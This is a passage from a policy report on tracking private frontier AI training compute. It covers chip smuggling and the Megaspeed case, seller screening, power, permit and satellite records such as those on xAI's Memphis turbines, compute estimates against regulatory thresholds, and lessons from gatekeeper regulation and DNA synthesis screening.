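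Frontier-scale orders may not go through a distributor. Distributors are unlikely to stock 100,000 GPUs, and Google delivers its TPUs as complete systems. Sellers can therefore most easily lose track of who the buyer is in small and medium-sized orders, though someone could combine many such orders into a large cluster.

### Smuggling cases

Smugglers exploit these weak points. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice charged four people living in the United States with sending Nvidia GPUs to China. Prosecutors alleged that the four used a shell company in Tampa and shipped about 400 A100s, an older chip, which together would be about as fast as 126 H100s.

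A larger case in December involved about $160 million of GPUs, which would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. According to Newsio (2025), prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses relabeled the hardware under fictitious names and described it as generic parts before export. California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* reports that the two men arrested ran technology companies in New York and Virginia. To a seller, an order from such a company could look like an ordinary domestic sale. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty in the same investigation.

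Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, according to the country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. The charges include fraud in the purchase of servers and carry prison terms of up to 20 years. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prosecutors added the money laundering charges in July. One executive faces charges over 917 servers, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware). If each server held eight accelerators, as is common, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

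By mid-November 2026, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Courts have yet to test most of the charges. The cases also don't show how often sellers' checks fail, because nobody publishes how many orders sellers refused. But they do show that a buyer with a plausible American company and a false story can get thousands of accelerators.

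An American frontier developer has much less reason to lie, since it may legally buy as many chips as it can afford. Seller reports would probably be more reliable for OpenAI or Meta than for the companies that export controls are meant to stop.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed operated on a much larger scale. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 and became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Even at $40,000 per chip, that would pay for 115,000 H100s, enough for a frontier-scale cluster if they were all in one place.

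Megaspeed called itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, so Nvidia almost certainly knew of it. Finding out who controlled it was much harder. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. That November a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. A seller that checked the incorporation date would have seen that it was well before the export restrictions, and a quick ownership check would have led to another Singapore company.

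Some of the money came from China. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, had a financing arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes internal documents reviewed by Reuters that record US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit. Some of the contracted hardware may not have been delivered, so the true quantity may be closer to Bloomberg's figure.

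None of the 11 red flags concerns the source of a buyer's money. Egan and Heim included money of unclear origin in their high-risk profile for cloud customers, and the source of funds might have been the most useful thing to ask about here.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) quotes a government statement that investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. A dominant seller can therefore cut off a customer within weeks, but Nvidia did so only after investigators had asked about Megaspeed, which had been buying for about two years.

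In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to send them any American product and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

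One allegation is that chips physically went on to China, which would have required a license. The other, reported by the New York Times, is that Megaspeed ran chips abroad for Alibaba. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (2026), also by Stanciuc, gives Alibaba's one-word response, "groundless". Such remote use may well have been legal before the 2026 remote access rule, so even a seller that knew all about Alibaba's role might have had no duty to refuse the order.

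Singapore's investigation shows how hard it is to reconstruct a chain of sales across borders. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had gone on to another country. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed foreign records. It says that the American server maker Supermicro gave only limited cooperation, despite repeated requests to US authorities for help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations, but they are still investigating the company. A reporting duty on sales inside the United States would mostly avoid this problem, because the seller, the buyer and the site would all be under one government.

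### Checking where the chips are

A seller normally doesn't know where a chip goes after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft would allow facility inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves.

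To locate a chip by signals, a trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 8 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. The chip would have to sign its reply with a secret key, or another device could answer in its place.

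The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing, so its later actions are better evidence than Foster's account. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialized clouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

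The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its prospects were good. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His approval was the last one the sponsors needed to attach it, but Congress still had to pass the combined bill and the president had to sign it.

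The Chip Security Act would give the government little information about private frontier training, because it covers chips shipped abroad and checks where they are, not who uses them. It would not cover a cluster in Texas, and a location check on a chip in Malaysia would return the same result whether the chip served a local bank or a Chinese developer. But if manufacturers build location checking into every chip they make, the government could later extend the checks to American sites without waiting for new hardware.

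### One dominant seller or many specialized makers

Nvidia still sells most of the accelerators that developers can buy for their own data centers. A regulator with access to its order book could see much of the market and notice if one buyer placed orders through different subsidiaries. The disadvantage is Nvidia's political influence. Faisal quotes Senator Jim Banks telling the company's chief executive that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill.

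If specialized makers took over much of the market, there would be more sellers to oversee, but each would probably make fewer and larger sales. Suppose developers buy 20 frontier-scale clusters a year. One dominant seller would handle all 20, along with thousands of smaller orders. Ten specialized makers might handle two each, deliver the machines themselves and send engineers to install them. Each would know its buyers and their sites well and could easily handle the paperwork for two customers.

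A developer could stay below a reporting threshold by buying from several makers, since no single maker would see all its purchases. Mixing chips would be awkward for one big training run, because chips from different makers need different software and run at different speeds, and the slower ones would hold up the rest. A developer with 30,000 chips from each of three makers would find it much easier to train three models than to train one on all 90,000. The developer could still evade a badly chosen threshold, unless the makers reported all large sales and the government added them up by buyer.

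A small maker that depends on its customer would be harder to rely on. Cerebras' agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $10 billion, and a company with one contract of that size has little reason to scrutinize the buyer. Some new makers might also be outside the United States and use little American technology.

Most of these makers would still depend on the same few foundries, the factories that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) required foundries to get a license to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. It made exceptions for approved designers and packaging companies, and for some other designers from trusted countries, but foundries had to collect information from designers in that last group and report it to the bureau. The 2026 remote access rule has since tightened the exceptions.

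A foundry knows who designed the chips it makes and how many it has made, but it usually can't know who will run them. It may not even know how powerful the chips are, because its contract can forbid it from analyzing the customer's confidential design file. The bureau therefore relied on features that companies can check without the file, such as the number of transistors and the generation of the manufacturing process.

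### Chips that their makers keep

Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so there is no buyer to screen. Google uses roughly a quarter of the computing power used by the five leading American developers, and seller screening would miss nearly all of Google's share, just as cloud screening does. The gap would grow if OpenAI or Anthropic moved much of its training to chips it designed itself.

But a sale still happens earlier in the chain, because none of these developers is known to run a factory that can make advanced accelerators. A foundry sells them the finished silicon, sometimes through a design partner such as Broadcom. If foundries reported how many accelerators they made for each designer, the government could estimate how quickly Google's fleet was growing. It would not learn how many of the chips Google kept, rented out or sold, or which it used for training.

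### Cost, confidentiality and resale

Checking a buyer would cost very little compared with the value of a frontier-scale order. Epoch AI's typical figure for computing hardware is $30 billion per gigawatt, so even a 10-megawatt cluster means an order of about $300 million, large enough for the seller to afford an independent site visit. Distributors that sell a few servers at a time can't afford such visits. Making them investigate every buyer would repeat the mistake of the 2024 proposed rule, which imposed the same minimum checks on small customers. Requiring checks only above a certain order size would solve this, if sellers counted related orders together.

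Confidentiality is a more serious concern because some sellers compete with their buyers. When Anthropic orders TPUs, Google learns how much capacity Anthropic is adding and when. If Google also had to ask what Anthropic planned to train, it would learn things no developer wants a competitor to know. The Validated End User program offers a model for avoiding this problem, because applicants sent their customer lists and security plans to the government. For a domestic sale, the seller could report only the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, and leave any further questions to the government.

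Resale is the hardest problem. Accelerators stay useful for years, and an American owner can sell them to another American company without telling the original seller. A location check would reveal a move to another city but not a change of owner in the same building. Renting also makes the seller's records less useful. The sales records for Colossus 1 would lead a regulator to xAI, not to Anthropic, which rents the site. To find out who trains models there, the regulator would also need xAI's customer records.

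## Can power, grid and permit records reveal a private training site?

A developer that owns its machines still has to house and power them. Buying land, connecting to the grid and putting up buildings all leave records, and satellites can photograph the site. This evidence can show that a large AI data center exists and roughly how much training it could do. It rarely shows who uses the machines, and almost never shows whether the machines are training a model.

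### The records and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | When it usually appears | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Utility or grid operator | Often years before the site opens | Location, megawatts requested, planned date |
| Utility contract | Utility and often the state regulator | Before the utility supplies power | Maximum power, length of contract, minimum payments |
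| Air permit | State or local air regulator | Before the company installs turbines or generators, if it follows the rules | Number and capacity of the generators, address, owner |
| Building and water permits | City, county or state | Before and during construction | Number of buildings, floor area, sometimes cooling capacity |
| Land record | County office, or a federal agency for public land | When the land changes hands or someone applies to use it | Buyer or applicant, boundaries |
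| Satellite image | Imaging companies and space agencies | From the clearing of the land onward | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, turbines |

Connection requests appear early because a utility may need years to add enough capacity for a large site. Some grid operators publish summaries of these requests. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, on its data center research, mentions that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers. But a request is only a plan, and a developer may ask several utilities to power the same project. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, therefore requires large customers to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state.

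Air permits are often the most informative records. Even a data center that runs entirely on grid power normally needs one for its diesel backup generators. The application lists the generators, and designers often install enough to power the whole site at its peak, although Epoch AI finds this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. An application for gas turbines may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

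Land records can be the first public trace of a project, but a deed does not show what the buyer will build. Applications to use federal land reveal more about what is planned. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* lists 17 proposals for data center campuses and 13 for broader AI infrastructure.

Satellite images are the only evidence in the table that doesn't depend on the developer filing anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The most frequently updated free images are too coarse to show individual cooling fans but sharp enough to follow construction. Google Earth's free images are sharper but generally older. Cooling equipment outside the building or on its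 roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation help distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse of the same size, which has loading bays and trucks.

Images can also reveal errors in a company's own account. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna had also been too optimistic in October 2024, when it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, its date for the initial phase was December 2026, which fits the images much better.

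### How Epoch AI estimates a site's size

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and its own searches of satellite images. It then looks for permits and company statements about each one. If it knows how many accelerators a site has and which type, it can calculate the site's power directly. Usually it doesn't know this, so it estimates power from the cooling equipment.

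Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site needs cooling in proportion to its power. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, measures it and counts its fans, and compares it with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies to estimate the whole site's peak power.

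At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the cooling water flow in the building's permit. The method did much worse at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers there for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

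Epoch AI estimates that about one in five of its IT power figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The product specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, which weakens the test.

Estimates of a site's power are more reliable when they draw on several independent sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six, including company statements, cooling equipment and estimates of the chips. The resulting figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

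To convert a site's power into computing capacity, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the site uses. If nobody has disclosed them, it assumes that the owner installed the chips it had bought about three months earlier. This assumption can add a larger error than the power estimate does. The two estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei site differ by a factor of four, depending on the type of chip.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It is probably much less likely to miss a frontier training site than AI computing capacity in general, because it looks for the largest sites first and most of its coverage is in the United States. Sites under 100 megawatts and sites in countries that don't publish permits are easier to miss.

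### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's sites on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi are the best-documented case of outsiders using such records to investigate a developer that owns its machines. The company opened its first data center in South Memphis, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that represents opponents of the turbines, wrote that the process took place behind closed doors and caught some local leaders by surprise.

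The public utility was fairly open about xAI's power supply. In July 2024 it published an annotated satellite image showing an existing 8-megawatt substation and the planned site of a 150-megawatt one. A later image shows a third substation about the same size as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 megawatts of capacity. The utility confirmed this in May 2025, when it announced that it was supplying xAI with 150 megawatts and expected to add 150 more in the fall.

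Grid records did not include the power that xAI generated on site with gas turbines. A Memphis coalition (2024) complained to the Shelby County Health Department in August that the turbines had no permits, and disputed that they were exempt as "nonroad engines", a legal category for movable equipment. Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper, reports that more than 30 temporary turbines ran on a 364-day basis. Because xAI ran them without a permit, the public could not learn from permit records how many there were.

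The law center had the site photographed from a small plane in March 2025 and counted 35 turbines. Local officials had said only 15 were running, but according to the NAACP, a civil rights organization, thermal images taken in April showed nearly all the turbines giving off substantial heat. DCD, a trade publication on data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists describe 15 turbines as permitted, while the law center says none were. The law center is probably right about air permits, since the county did not grant one until July.

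The county announced that permit on 2 July 2025, allowing 15 turbines to stay. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that a satellite image from the day before showed at least 24. By 19 October, the number visible had fallen to 12. In December, the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which opposed the permit, puts the capacity of the 15 turbines at nearly 250 megawatts. The utility's figure of 150 megawatts was therefore probably less than half what the site could draw in the spring of 2025.

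xAI then did much the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2. It put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that its subsidiary MZX Tech had bought in July 2025. That month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in April, reconstructs what happened next. Its best evidence is a series of emails from xAI's consultants to the regulator that give the arrival date of each of the first 18 turbines and the plan to reach 27 by 18 December. The state had kept a good record of the plant, even though it had not required a permit. Photographs from 31 October show 18 turbines, and a thermal camera showed at least nine of them running. Satellite images from February, March and April 2026 show at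 least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

The number of turbines kept growing. According to the NAACP (2026), the state issued an air permit in March 2026 for a plant with 41 turbines, but the lawsuit concerns turbines that were already running without a permit. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* later put the number of unpermitted turbines at 59. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, so it has an interest in the case.

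Federal regulators were slow to act. The Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines like these need permits before running, but Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines operating nearly two weeks later. In April 2026, *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a statement on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's website, complained that the agency had still taken no action.

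In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI on national security grounds. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the court denied that request on 19 October and xAI's own on 30 October. Judge Debra Brown wrote that the plant was not a "mobile source" under the federal rules that Mississippi follows, and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court.

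The case continues, but if other courts agree, developers will have to apply for permits before they install such turbines, and the public will learn about them much sooner. The penalties may be too small to make developers comply. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation would therefore lead to at most about $45 million in penalties a year, which is what Google alone pays SpaceX for computing every day and a half.

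The clearest official statement that the turbines power AI training came from a Justice Department filing, and the government disclosed this because it wanted to protect the plant. Bigica (2026), in *DOJ Intervenes in xAI Gas Turbine Lawsuit, Citing National Security*, reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared that the turbines power Colossus 2, which xAI uses to train and upgrade its Grok models. None of the permits, emails or photographs established that the turbines powered a training run.

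### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose the records point to a site with 100 megawatts of total power. If cooling and other overheads add 20% to the power of the computing equipment, about 83 megawatts are left for the equipment itself. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, so the site can hold about 60,000 of them. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could perform

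60,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is well above the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 and more than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. On the same assumptions, the 495 megawatts at Southaven in April 2026 could support about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the Grok 4 estimate. (Some of those turbines may have been spares, and Colossus 2 may have had other power too.)

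The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the 100-megawatt site could perform anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use, would raise the figure to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ because an H100 processes them twice as fast. Extending the run from 90 days to nine months would triple the total. But if the owner used half of the machines to serve customers, the original figure would fall to about 0.9 × 10²⁶, just below the threshold. Power records can therefore show that a site is capable of a very large run, but not that its owner has crossed a particular threshold.

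Better hardware would weaken this evidence. If accelerators did ten times as much work per unit of electricity, a 10-megawatt site could perform the same 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Ten megawatts is far below the size at which American states apply special rules to large electricity users. Texas Senate Bill 6 sets the threshold at 75 megawatts unless the state's utility commission chooses a lower one. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives 150 megawatts for Alabama. Compute Law Blog gives 50 for Florida (*Florida utility connection and power contracts for AI data centers*) and 100 for Georgia (*Georgia Power and Public Service Commission rules for AI data centers*).

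| State | Large-user threshold | 90-day run at the threshold, with H100s | The same, with hardware ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 50 MW | 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Texas | 75 MW | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Georgia | 100 MW | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 19 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Alabama | 150 MW | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even with H100s, a developer could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on about 54 megawatts, which is below the threshold in all these states except Florida. With the better hardware, a site just under Florida's threshold could perform nearly twice as much computation as the Grok 4 run.

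However, other developers could also buy the better hardware, and they would probably use it to train larger models rather than to save electricity. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which is tenfold in about 17 months. If hardware took longer than that to become ten times as efficient, the largest training runs would need more power than they do now. Power records would still help identify the sites capable of the largest runs, but would miss a growing number of runs above any fixed compute threshold.

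### What the records leave out

A permit usually names the site's owner or operator, who may not be the user. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 since May 2026, but the turbine permit, substations and cooling equipment there do not show this. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much of it each customer has, because developers and cloud companies often keep their arrangements secret.

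The records also don't show what the machines are doing. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the sites in its database to experiment on, train and deploy models. A thermal camera can show that a turbine is running, but its exhaust heat looks the same whether the site is training a model or answering users' questions.

Detailed power measurements might reveal more than permits or contracts. Kimpson and colleagues' simulation detected nearly all the training runs that an operator didn't try to hide. But it used a data center's power draw over time, whereas a permit or contract normally gives only the maximum. A utility could collect more detailed readings from its meter, but could share them only if the law allowed it. At a site that generates its own power, only the owner would have these readings.

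Satellite images have a similar limitation. The Federation of American Scientists considers them better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where the main visible activity may be cars in the parking lot. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power but largely right about the chips.

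These records can also miss training sites in existing buildings. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center, and a developer could install accelerators in a building that already has a substation and permits. If it rents the space, the electricity contract will probably be in the landlord's name. Epoch AI estimates that one of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium accelerators, even though these buildings have no obvious external fans. It expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but chips that needed less cooling would make such buildings more useful.

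### Confidentiality, project companies and off-grid power

Developers often try to keep a project quiet while they negotiate for land and power. They may give it a code name and ask local officials and utilities to sign confidentiality agreements. The developer of a large data center proposed for Bessemer, Alabama, for example, calls it Project Marvel. These agreements can delay public knowledge for months, but the construction site is still visible in satellite images. Nor do the agreements necessarily keep information from regulators. Alabama Power says it sends the full electricity contract to the state's Public Service Commission and attorney general, and withholds parts of it only from the public.

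A project company can hide the developer's name for longer. A search of land records for xAI would have missed the Southaven plant, because the owner was MZX Tech, a company registered in Wyoming. The connection was easy to find in the regulator's files, since the xAI executive who wrote about the turbines was also authorized to sign for MZX Tech. A more careful developer could use an outside law firm and a manager with no public link to the developer. A rule requiring applicants to name their ultimate parent company would solve much of this problem with little burden, though it would not identify a tenant.

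A site that generates all its own power needs no grid connection request or electricity contract. Large gas turbines leave some other evidence, because they need air permits and a fuel supply, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above. Epoch AI also expects almost every site that starts with its own power to join the grid eventually. Some data centers will instead connect directly to existing power plants. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that in December 2025 federal regulators ordered PJM, the largest US grid operator, to write clear rules for these connections. Those rules could create a record with the grid operator even when the electricity never crosses the public network.

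Off-grid power would be much easier to overlook at a small site with efficient hardware. One of the smaller turbines at Southaven generates 13 megawatts, enough for the whole 10-megawatt site in the example above. Federal rules require the strictest kind of air permit for a plant that could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. At Southaven's average rate, a 13-megawatt turbine would emit about 45 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Mississippi would still require an ordinary state permit, but one turbine would attract far less attention than 27.

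### New disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

American states have adopted several rules on large electricity users since 2025, mainly to stop data centers from raising other customers' bills. Georgia has required special contracts for its largest users since February 2025, and its Public Service Commission reviews each one 30 days before signing. Florida told utilities to submit new terms for large users by 1 October 2026. Regulators can learn the size of a site from such rules before it opens. But they have little reason to ask what the computers will do, since a training run and a chatbot service that use the same amount of power cost about the same to supply.

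Much of this information can remain secret, as it has in Alabama. A law enacted there in April 2026 lets the Public Service Commission decide whether an electricity contract with a large data center protects other customers. The commission first proposed that contracts would be approved automatically unless it rejected them within 60 days. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, describes later terms with a 45-day limit and no required vote. The institute also found that the public copies of three contracts left out the maximum power, which an outsider would need to estimate how many accelerators a site could hold.

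The final rules came in October. They require more public disclosure but still allow large projects to go ahead without a vote, according to *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There’s a Loophole* (Pillion, 2026). Later that month, *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (Pillion, 2026) quoted a critic from a renewable energy association who said that "the numbers that matter most are still secret."

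No federal system combines these state records. In late November 2026, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules developers face as more fractured than ever. A regulator looking for training sites would have the same trouble, because the relevant files are spread across state commissions, county offices and utilities.

The European Union already collects much of this information centrally. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a follow-up regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their owner, operator, location, installed power, and energy and water use to a European database each year. Alabama's threshold is 300 times as high. Even the hypothetical 10-megawatt training site would have to report under the EU rules. But the EU publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual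 sites confidential, and the reports don't cover what the computers are used for.

The European Commission has since proposed further rules on disclosing energy and water efficiency. By the end of September 2026 the proposal was in a two-month scrutiny period, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. Efficiency figures would help buyers and local residents compare data centers, but they are very weak evidence of whether anyone is training a frontier model at a site.

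## What happened in other fields when a screened activity moved in-house?

Laboratories can print their own DNA, and people can hold cryptocurrency without an exchange. Archegos, the investment firm that collapsed in 2021, managed only its founder's money. Each avoided a check that normally applies to companies serving outside customers. Regulators tried to restore these checks through companies that the laboratories, cryptocurrency holders and Archegos still needed, but none of the three gaps has fully closed.

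### When a third party's check works

The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve false accounts is one example. Kraakman set out four conditions for this kind of enforcement to work:

- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it
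- gatekeepers lack enough private incentive to prevent it
- gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them
- legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost

Cloud screening meets the last condition fairly well, because few customers need a frontier-scale cluster and billing records already show the cluster's size. The first condition is harder to apply, because training a large model is not misconduct.

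The third condition is not met when developers can supply their own computing. A developer that does not want a cloud company to report it can buy its own machines, and higher penalties for cloud companies will not make it return to the cloud.

The third condition also requires gatekeepers to be willing to act. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists well-known weaknesses, including that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Legislators also have little settled law to copy. Even in securities markets, Gerner-Beuerle (2017) found no commonly accepted contours of gatekeeper liability, in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*.

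### From an outside check to a self-report

In 2017 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal described regulation as a relationship among a regulator, an intermediary and a target whose behavior the regulator wants to affect. Regulators use intermediaries for their expertise, independence, legitimacy and practical capacity, including access to the target.

In cloud screening, the provider is the intermediary and the developer is the target. A developer that buys its own machines fills both roles. It has better access and more expertise than any cloud company, but it isn't independent, so its records are self-reported. Falsifying the records of a rented training run normally requires deceiving the provider or colluding with it, whereas an owner can falsify its records alone.

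Tax data give some idea of how much outside reporting matters. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that in 2014 to 2016 Americans misreported about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The figure was about 6% for interest, dividends and other income that third parties report but usually don't withhold tax from, and 55% for income that nobody else reports, such as the profits of many small businesses. This suggests that outside reporting accounts for most of the difference, though business profits are also harder to calculate than wages, even for honest taxpayers.

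Unlike a small cash business, a frontier developer has auditors, investors and thousands of employees, any of whom might expose a false report, and a regulator could afford to inspect every frontier developer. Its self-reports should therefore be much more reliable than those behind the 55% figure, though they would still be least reliable when the developer had the most to hide.

### DNA synthesis

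Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how this became standard practice. Five large manufacturers announced a common protocol in November 2009, and the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance in October 2010. The guidance, which was voluntary like the protocol, asked companies to verify customers, look for red flags, take unresolved concerns to the government and keep records for eight years.

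A laboratory can avoid these checks by buying a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises. In October 2007, a report by the J. Craig Venter Institute and two partners named the machines' owners as one of three points where the government could intervene. But US guidance did not cover their manufacturers until October 2023, when it recommended that manufacturers sell machines capable of making dangerous sequences only to legitimate customers, build screening into the equipment, and track its use.

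When the department proposed covering the machines in 2022, several commenters noted that manufacturers would have to track each one throughout its life, and that the draft did not explain how. Sellers of AI accelerators would have the same difficulty after a resale.

Executive Order 14110 turned the guidance into a funding condition. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were supposed to buy DNA and synthesizers only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* noted that this left the existing framework's status uncertain.

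The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The new policy covers the use of the machines as well as their sale, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group. A synthesizer must not run a job unless a screener verified by the standards agency NIST has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can immediately lose their federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

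This restores the outside check even though the laboratory owns the machine, because another party must approve each job. Neither the cryptocurrency rules nor the response to Archegos went as far.

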